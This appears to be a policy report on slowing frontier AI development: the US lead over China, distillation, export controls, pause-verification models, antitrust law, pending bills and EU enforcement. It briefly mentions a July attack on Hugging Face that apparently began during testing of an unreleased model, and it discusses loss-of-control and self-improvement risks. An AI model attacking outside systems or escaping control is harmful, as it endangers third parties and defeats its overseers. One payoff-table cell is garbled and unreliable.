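| How far behind is China? | 4 to 8 months | AI Futures Project |
| How far behind is China? | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Amodei, as reported by Freedom Bunker |
| How far behind would it be if it couldn't follow American work? | 13 to 14 months | ChinaTalk |
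| How long would it take to catch up if the US halted? | About a year | AI Futures Project |

Forecasts about one model are similar. Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview in April 2026. ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* reports that a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, also called Z.ai, predicted China would match it by the end of the year, while a think tank estimated February 2027. That would be a gap of eight to ten months. According to a White House report that Kumari cites second-hand, the United States has 74% of the world's computing power.

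The estimate of 13 to 14 months also starts from computing power. IFP calculates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that Chinese companies make up half of that lead by training on American models' outputs, though it had little evidence for this.

AI Futures' estimate of a year concerns a halt, and Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains why a lead of six months could take twice as long to close. Suppose that each month the follower makes progress of

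a + δ × G

where a is the contribution of its own research, G is the gap, and δ is the share of the gap it closes each month by copying. Measure everything in months of American progress at today's speed. A follower that is six months behind, keeps pace with the leader, and would need 12 months to catch up after a halt must have an a of about 0.2 and a δ of about 13%. Copying therefore supplies about 80% of its progress. If the leader halted, the follower would close more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months. It would need another six for the rest, because there would be less and less left to copy.

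The 80% is an estimate based on AI Futures' judgement about the one-year catch-up time. If the lead were eight months and catching up still took a year, copying would supply 58%.

### How Chinese companies follow American ones

The best-known method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a more capable model's answers. In September, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the architecture.

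American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and try to block suspicious customers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. ChinaTalk doubts that the problem is solved. Resellers offer access to Claude through overseas proxies, and some sell their users' conversations as training data. Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect a model's coding ability, the skill most useful for automating AI research. A customer can still see which files a coding agent edits and which commands it runs, and can test whether the code works.

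Followers have other advantages too. They can read about methods that American researchers have already shown to work, and buy training tasks for a fraction of the price a few months after the leaders did. American companies are also far from able to keep out a determined government, according to the AI Futures Project, so China might steal a superhuman model soon after an American company built one. If companies slowed down and spent the time on security, the United States could end up with a larger lead when it matters most.

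Chinese companies also depend on foreign chips. IFP estimates that China gets nearly a quarter of its AI computing power from chips rented remotely and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. An American rule that took effect on 19 November restricts these rentals. Under guidance issued on 1 December, some data centre operators that already serve Chinese companies must get permission by 17 February 2027 to keep serving them, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

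Both kinds of pressure seem to be having an effect. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5 partly because of the defences against distillation, and that the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mainly slows the updates between flagship models, while a chip shortage slows the large pretraining runs needed to build the flagships.

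Chinese companies are good at getting more out of few chips. ChinaTalk doubts that this makes up for the shortage, because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and American companies can copy Chinese inventions.

### Slower research or later release

How a slowdown affects the American lead depends on whether companies do less capability research, for example because of a compute cap, or continue research at full speed and release their models later. ChinaTalk expects slower research to shrink the lead without eliminating it, and later releases to preserve or even widen it.

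Gan's equation can illustrate both cases. Suppose American research runs at half speed for a year. If China continued at its old speed, it would gain six months and catch up. But Chinese companies have less to copy as the gap narrows, so with the numbers above, the gap would fall only from six months of progress to three. China would still appear six months behind by release date, because the Americans, at half speed, needed six months to make those three months of progress. Officials who looked only at release dates would not see that the lead had shrunk.

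Now suppose American research continues at full speed but companies hold every new model back for an extra six months. Chinese companies narrow the gap with the models on sale, and after six months their best model is less than two months behind. But it is nearly eight months behind the unreleased models inside American companies, up from six at the start. Once releases resume, the gap with the unreleased models keeps growing towards 12 months.

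This second result assumes that Chinese companies learn only from released models, so it wouldn't hold after a theft. A release delay also doesn't reduce the in-house danger. American companies would lose some revenue under either policy, though ChinaTalk argues that this revenue wouldn't necessarily go to their Chinese competitors.

If China also slowed down when the United States did, the whole world would gain time. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks the United States could slow down alone for up to about a year, and speed up again if China was about to take the lead. But Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary, which is far longer than any estimate of the US lead.

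### A domestic limit can raise the global risk

In Gan's full model, research in both China and the United States speeds up as their AI systems improve, and either country can cause a catastrophe. China races while the United States follows one of five policies. The results depend on whether the first country to build AI that outperforms top experts can end the danger from the other country's project.

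| American policy while China races | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | If the danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly limit on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Only older models may do AI research | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |

The percentages come from a scenario that starts with very high risk, so the comparison between policies matters more than the exact values. A risk limit and an age limit on research models both cause most of their delay late, which is an advantage if only American companies are considered. In this scenario, the late delay gives China time to catch up when the systems are most dangerous, so two projects are building them instead of one. Fixed compute shares spread the delay more evenly, though much of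 their benefit here comes from the extra safety research.

### Widening the lead with export controls

Amodei proposes slowing down while widening the lead over China. He wants the United States and its allies to stop selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, prevent smuggling and remote access, and protect model weights. Kumari reports that Amodei thinks these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

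In Gan's model, halving the growth of China's research capacity, as chip controls might do, adds 1.3 months to the time China needs to catch up. Halving the rate at which China copies adds 2.9 months. Gan does not estimate the cost or feasibility of either, but the comparison suggests that security and measures against distillation deserve at least as much attention as chips.

China can retaliate against export controls. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that China could restrict rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and that American data centres use many Chinese components. The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 will be critical for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

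The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. In that model, greater fear of a catastrophe stops the laggard from sprinting, but a shortage of chips does not. So export controls can buy time for a slowdown, but Beijing also needs its own reasons to join one.

### Why an agreement may have a time limit

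Gan also examines a pause in which both countries agree to stop capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. The gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips. If the follower cheats from the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it starts cheating after one year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The leader therefore has less time to discover the cheating and restart its own research if the cheating starts later in the pause.

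Gan gives each outcome a value. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if they race. A country that cheats without an answer gets 3.2, and one that waits while the other cheats gets 0.6. If inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability p, cheating is worth

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2

on average, which is no better than complying once p reaches about 32%. The probability depends on how thorough the monitoring is and how long the inspectors have:

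p = 1 − e^(−m × w)

where m is the rate at which monitoring would turn up the cheating, in findings per month, and w is the response window in months. As w shrinks, m has to rise, and each country's monitoring bill rises with it. Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. In the example, that limit is reached when the window falls to 6.9 months, in month 18.9 of the pause.

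| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs a month to restart | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every 3 months instead of every 6 | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

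Matched safety research makes cooperation safer, and so more valuable compared with cheating. If monitoring costs half as much, the limit has no effect, because after month 31.8 a cheater could no longer catch up before the planned restart.

These dates are illustrative. Gan had no evidence for the values and took the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, so the model can't confirm those estimates. It assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that the follower always has 12 months to respond to cheating by the leader. If that response time also shrinks, the agreement may hold only until month 12.4. With the scenario's own, much higher risks, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, and the follower would know this.

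Even in the original example, a country that cheats at the start has a 68% chance of catching up before it is discovered. Monitoring makes cheating a bad bet but doesn't prevent it, which may not satisfy a government that fears for its survival.

If chips accumulate during a pause, each country has less time to respond to cheating, even though neither has built a better model. This general point is more certain than any specific date. It is a problem for Plan A, whose pause would last five years. An agreement that also limited new chips, as MIRI's could, would make the response time shrink more slowly.

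### What Washington and Beijing have done

The clearest result of the talks so far is a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced when Xi Jinping visited in September. Amodei welcomed it. The hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

According to Kumari, Amodei's September essay sets out several levels of cooperation between governments. They could begin by banning certain dangerous uses of AI, then test models for acute risks, set up a global standards body, and perhaps limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He considers a broad limit on AI progress much harder to agree on, because the reward for cheating could be enormous. Any deal would need either strong verification or terms narrow enough that a country could survive the other's cheating.

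Gordon Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, doubts that Beijing would take part in a broad pause and argues that China's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American advantage. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, preserve American dominance and shut China out of global governance, in a passage quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The export controls in Amodei's plan make that accusation easy to believe in Beijing. Lifland favours an immediate pause, which would serve partly to show China that the United States is serious.

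China's government has slowed its own companies before. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI. Those rules were mostly about political content, but Sheehan thinks the same system could deal with AI that helps hackers. In July 2026, Chinese officials were reportedly talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting exports of model weights, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*, although Xi had just reaffirmed his support for open-source AI. If a Chinese company matches Mythos this winter, Beijing will have to decide whether to let anyone download the company's model.

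## Who could impose the limits, and what stands in the way?

China's regulators can block a model's release until they approve it. No American authority has a general power like this, so a limit in the United States would have to come from an agreement among the companies, an order from the president or a new law. The European Union already has strong powers, but mainly over models that companies sell there.

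### An agreement among the companies

Suppose two equally strong companies share a market worth $100 billion in profit. If both go at the same speed, each earns $50 billion. If only one races, it earns $80 billion and the other earns $20 billion. Each company that races also raises the risk of a disaster, at an expected cost of $20 billion to itself and $20 billion to its rival. The table gives each company's result in billions of dollars.

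| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 60 |
| A races | A 60, B 10 less than by racing too, so 0 | A 10, B 10 |

A and B are each $10 billion better off racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get $10 billion each, when they could have had $50 billion each by pacing. A promise doesn't change these payoffs, but a penalty of more than $10 billion for racing would make pacing the better choice for both. The companies could write such a penalty into a contract, but no court will enforce a contract that breaks antitrust law.

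The Sherman Act forbids competitors to restrain trade unreasonably. As the law firm Holland & Knight explains, courts treat a bare agreement to restrict output as illegal without asking about its effects. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, they weigh its benefits for competition against its harms. A promise by rivals to train fewer or weaker models could count as restricting output. In a similar case in 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because cheap engineering would be dangerous. Holland & Knight thinks a court would view companies much more favourably if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable, but that would not be an agreement on pace.

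Existing safe harbours have the same gap. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will weigh the benefits of a joint research project, and limits damages if the companies notify the government. These protections would help a shared safety laboratory more than a pact to slow down. A 2014 policy statement reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement doesn't necessarily cover the pace of development or the timing of releases. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024 and are consulting on new ones, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*.

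AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators tried to add one to the annual defence bill. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), replied that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". The Justice Department's antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, was friendlier and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

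Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. One suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. The same expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Guidance is probably enough for companies that want to share test methods or incident reports. It is too weak for an agreement on the pace of development, because a letter from the Justice Department doesn't stop a customer from suing for triple damages. Legal protection for such an agreement would require a statute that names the permitted limits, such as a waiting period, and forbids companies to discuss prices or customers. The statute should also require officials to attend the companies' discussions, let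 smaller developers join on equal terms, and expire unless Congress renews it.

Companies do not need an exemption to obey a government limit. One of the Chamber's experts preferred government limits, arguing that the major developers have already shown they lack the incentive to keep AI safe.

### What the president can do

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a framework under which developers may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

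Older statutes give a president some leverage. Export-control law can restrict where chips and model weights go, but it does not limit domestic training. President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs, a requirement that Trump revoked in 2025. Section 708 of that act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement sponsored by the government. Officials used it during the pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Congress designed it for emergency preparedness and expanding supply, so a court might not accept it as a defence for an agreement to slow AI development.

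Trump has preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
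2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord covers training as well as release, unlike some of the bills in Congress. But each company chooses its own auditor, there is no common test, and nobody can punish a company that ignores the findings. The accord also sets no limit on speed. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed that day never to "stifle" AI, and a few days earlier he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

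### The votes in Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
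| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 31 |

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast at 80,000 Hours, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, but he doubts that a strong one could survive a veto at today's level of concern. Congress could attach some measures to bills that a president would find hard to refuse, such as the defence budget, starting with popular measures such as protecting model weights from theft. It could also question company staff under oath about which models they are training and how much compute they are using, which would make public what companies now keep private.

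The main bills differ in whether they reach models that only the developer's own staff use.

| Bill | Main power | Models used only in-house |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Covered |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident | Not covered |
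| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) would review models before release, for 30 days or up to 60 | Not covered |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No release of superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development until a new agency exists | Covered by the pause |

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the first and last of these. The Sanders–Casar ban defines superintelligence partly by its ability to accelerate AI research. Models already seem to accelerate research at Anthropic, so someone would have to decide how much acceleration the definition requires.

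Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the July attack on Hugging Face. Under the bill, companies that defy an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured tests, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The attack began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have covered it.

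The FRONTIER Act is a better starting point. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, and may go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. The rewrite would make the bill more useful for pacing, but the bill could then lose the Republican votes it needs in the Senate.

### What the polls measure

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. According to Wiblin, 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote.

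These figures make it hard to argue that voters want companies to go as fast as possible, but they don't show support for a waiting period or a compute cap. The exit poll question covered AI and data centres together, and people can oppose a data centre because of its effect on their electricity bills. Gallup's question didn't mention what respondents might lose from a slowdown.

Wiblin expects that only another shock, at least as alarming as the July attack, will change Trump's mind or produce a majority that can override him. Politicians would then want a simple message, which he guesses will be "ban superintelligence". He wants people to draft good laws now, because nobody will have time to do it carefully in the weeks after a disaster.

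### State laws and federal preemption

A federal law can preempt, or override, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would make the federal rules a minimum and let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

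Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing, and that a federal law should replace it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

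Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, said at a debate that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a fair complaint about laws on age verification or chatbots, which many businesses have to obey, but a much weaker one about frontier safety laws. California's frontier safety law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, who can afford lawyers in several states.

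Doug Fiefia, a Republican lawmaker from Utah, opposes even a three-year freeze on state AI laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that his own AI safety bill died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Amodei also wants a federal floor, and thezvi would let federal law override state law only on the specific matters it covers.

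A federal floor is the better design for limits that may have to tighten quickly, but it will cause disputes about which law is stricter. A 90-day waiting period is clearly stricter than a 60-day one. It is harder to compare a state law that makes auditors publish their findings with a federal law that gives them more access but keeps the findings secret. Congress could reduce these disputes by listing the matters on which states may go further.

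### Liability for harm

thezvi quotes Amodei's view that companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI safety law should not protect them from lawsuits. If a company could defend itself by showing that it had passed an audit, it would have less reason to deal with dangers that the auditors missed.

Liability can make pacing more profitable than racing. In the two-company example, suppose a company that races has to compensate its rival for the $20 billion of expected harm. Racing alone then earns it $40 billion instead of $60 billion, which is less than the $50 billion each company earns if both pace. If its rival races, pacing earns it $20 billion after compensation, compared with $10 billion from racing.

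No company could pay for a real catastrophe. If a disaster would cause $1 trillion of damage and the company could pay at most $200 billion, it has reason to act as if the damage were a fifth as large. Victims may also struggle to prove which company's model was responsible. Bills such as the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. They would help with harms on the scale of a hacking attack, but limits on the most dangerous work have to apply before the harm occurs.

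### The European Union's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model using its own staff or independent experts, with access to source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

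It is unclear whether these powers apply to a model used only inside a company. Most duties begin when a developer places a model on the European market, and the Act exempts earlier research and development. Its preamble also excludes models used for purely internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but does not itself create duties.

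The Commission has a better case when the developer plans to sell the model in Europe, because its guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with the main pretraining run. Its case is weak against a company that trains a model in California, uses it only to build the next one and never offers it to Europeans, which is how recursive self-improvement could happen. The threat of losing European customers might still persuade such a company to cooperate.

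### Would incumbents write the rules?

Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the AI laws in New York and Illinois, and would find a federal law modelled on them easier to accept, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company also helped with the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Axios. Large companies can afford audits that would ruin a small rival, so they may support rules that look burdensome but keep competitors out.

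Defenders of the rules can reply that regulators need the companies' technical knowledge, and that a speed limit gives followers time to catch up with the leaders. This reply works better for some designs than for others. A waiting period affects only companies that are already building frontier models. A fixed cap on training compute can protect incumbents, because they may keep selling models that exceed the cap while nobody else is allowed to build one. If research compute is capped at a percentage of each company's total, the company with the most chips can still do the most research. Lawmakers can reduce these advantages by exempting small developers, funding audits through a revenue-based levy, and publishing companies' proposed changes to a bill.

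### Could officials abuse a power to block models?

Governments have used licences to threaten their critics. In 1972, while the Washington Post was investigating Watergate, President Nixon was recorded saying the paper would have trouble renewing its television licences. His allies then challenged the licences of its stations in Florida. The Post kept them after an expensive fight. An official with power over AI releases could similarly delay the model of a company that had offended the president.

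Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let officials block a model only over four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. Outside experts would assess the model first, and the law would guard against political favouritism. Written reasons, a deadline and a quick appeal to a court would help too. Under the American AI Security Act, a company may release its model if the NSA doesn't finish the required review by the deadline. This stops officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it could let a dangerous one through if the agency is short of staff.

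A uniform limit, such as a 60-day waiting period, is harder to use against one company than a judgement about "imminent catastrophic risk" is, but it will let some dangerous models through and delay some safe ones.

### Would limits concentrate control?

Allowing only a few approved companies and their regulators to use the strongest models would give them power over everyone else. Amodei warns that governments could use AI for mass surveillance or to command armies of drones that never refuse an unlawful order.

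Control of AI is already concentrated in a few companies, and racing would not spread it if the winner's models improved much faster than everybody else's. But some limits would concentrate it further, such as a long delay before release, which keeps the public on weaker models while insiders use stronger ones. By contrast, an age limit on the models used for AI research usually gives customers each new model before the company can use it for that research. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed federal charters would divide control by letting a company own computing infrastructure or the AI systems that run on it, but not both.

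### Costs, and the risk of passing the wrong law

According to Axios, about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and roughly a third of the country's wealth depends on those shares. A slowdown in AI development could therefore hurt people who have never bought an AI product.

The loss depends heavily on how the limits are designed. If investors discount future profits at 10% a year, delaying all of them by one year reduces their present value by about 9%. The actual loss could be larger, because chips lose value while they sit idle and frightened investors may sell shares for less than they are worth. Still, a delay costs investors far less than a ban on the products they expect. Users would lose little at first under a cap on research compute, because it frees chips to serve them, but they would wait longer for better models.

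Anton Leicht argued in *Press Play To Continue* (March 2026) that Congress would choose a worse design. He thought a pause could pass only with the support of a coalition angry about jobs, energy use and big technology companies, and that people worried about catastrophe would have little say in the details. Congress might restrict data centres or releases but not work inside the companies. Without a treaty, chips and researchers would move to countries with fewer safeguards. He would start with transparency and outside audits, and add narrow rules once these had exposed specific failures.

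Leicht also thought no moderate politicians wanted a gentler version of a pause, but the bipartisan bills since then have weakened that claim. His warning about the details has held up better. Voters approved more than 40 local measures against data centres in November, while the Kill Switch Act still leaves out tests of unreleased models.
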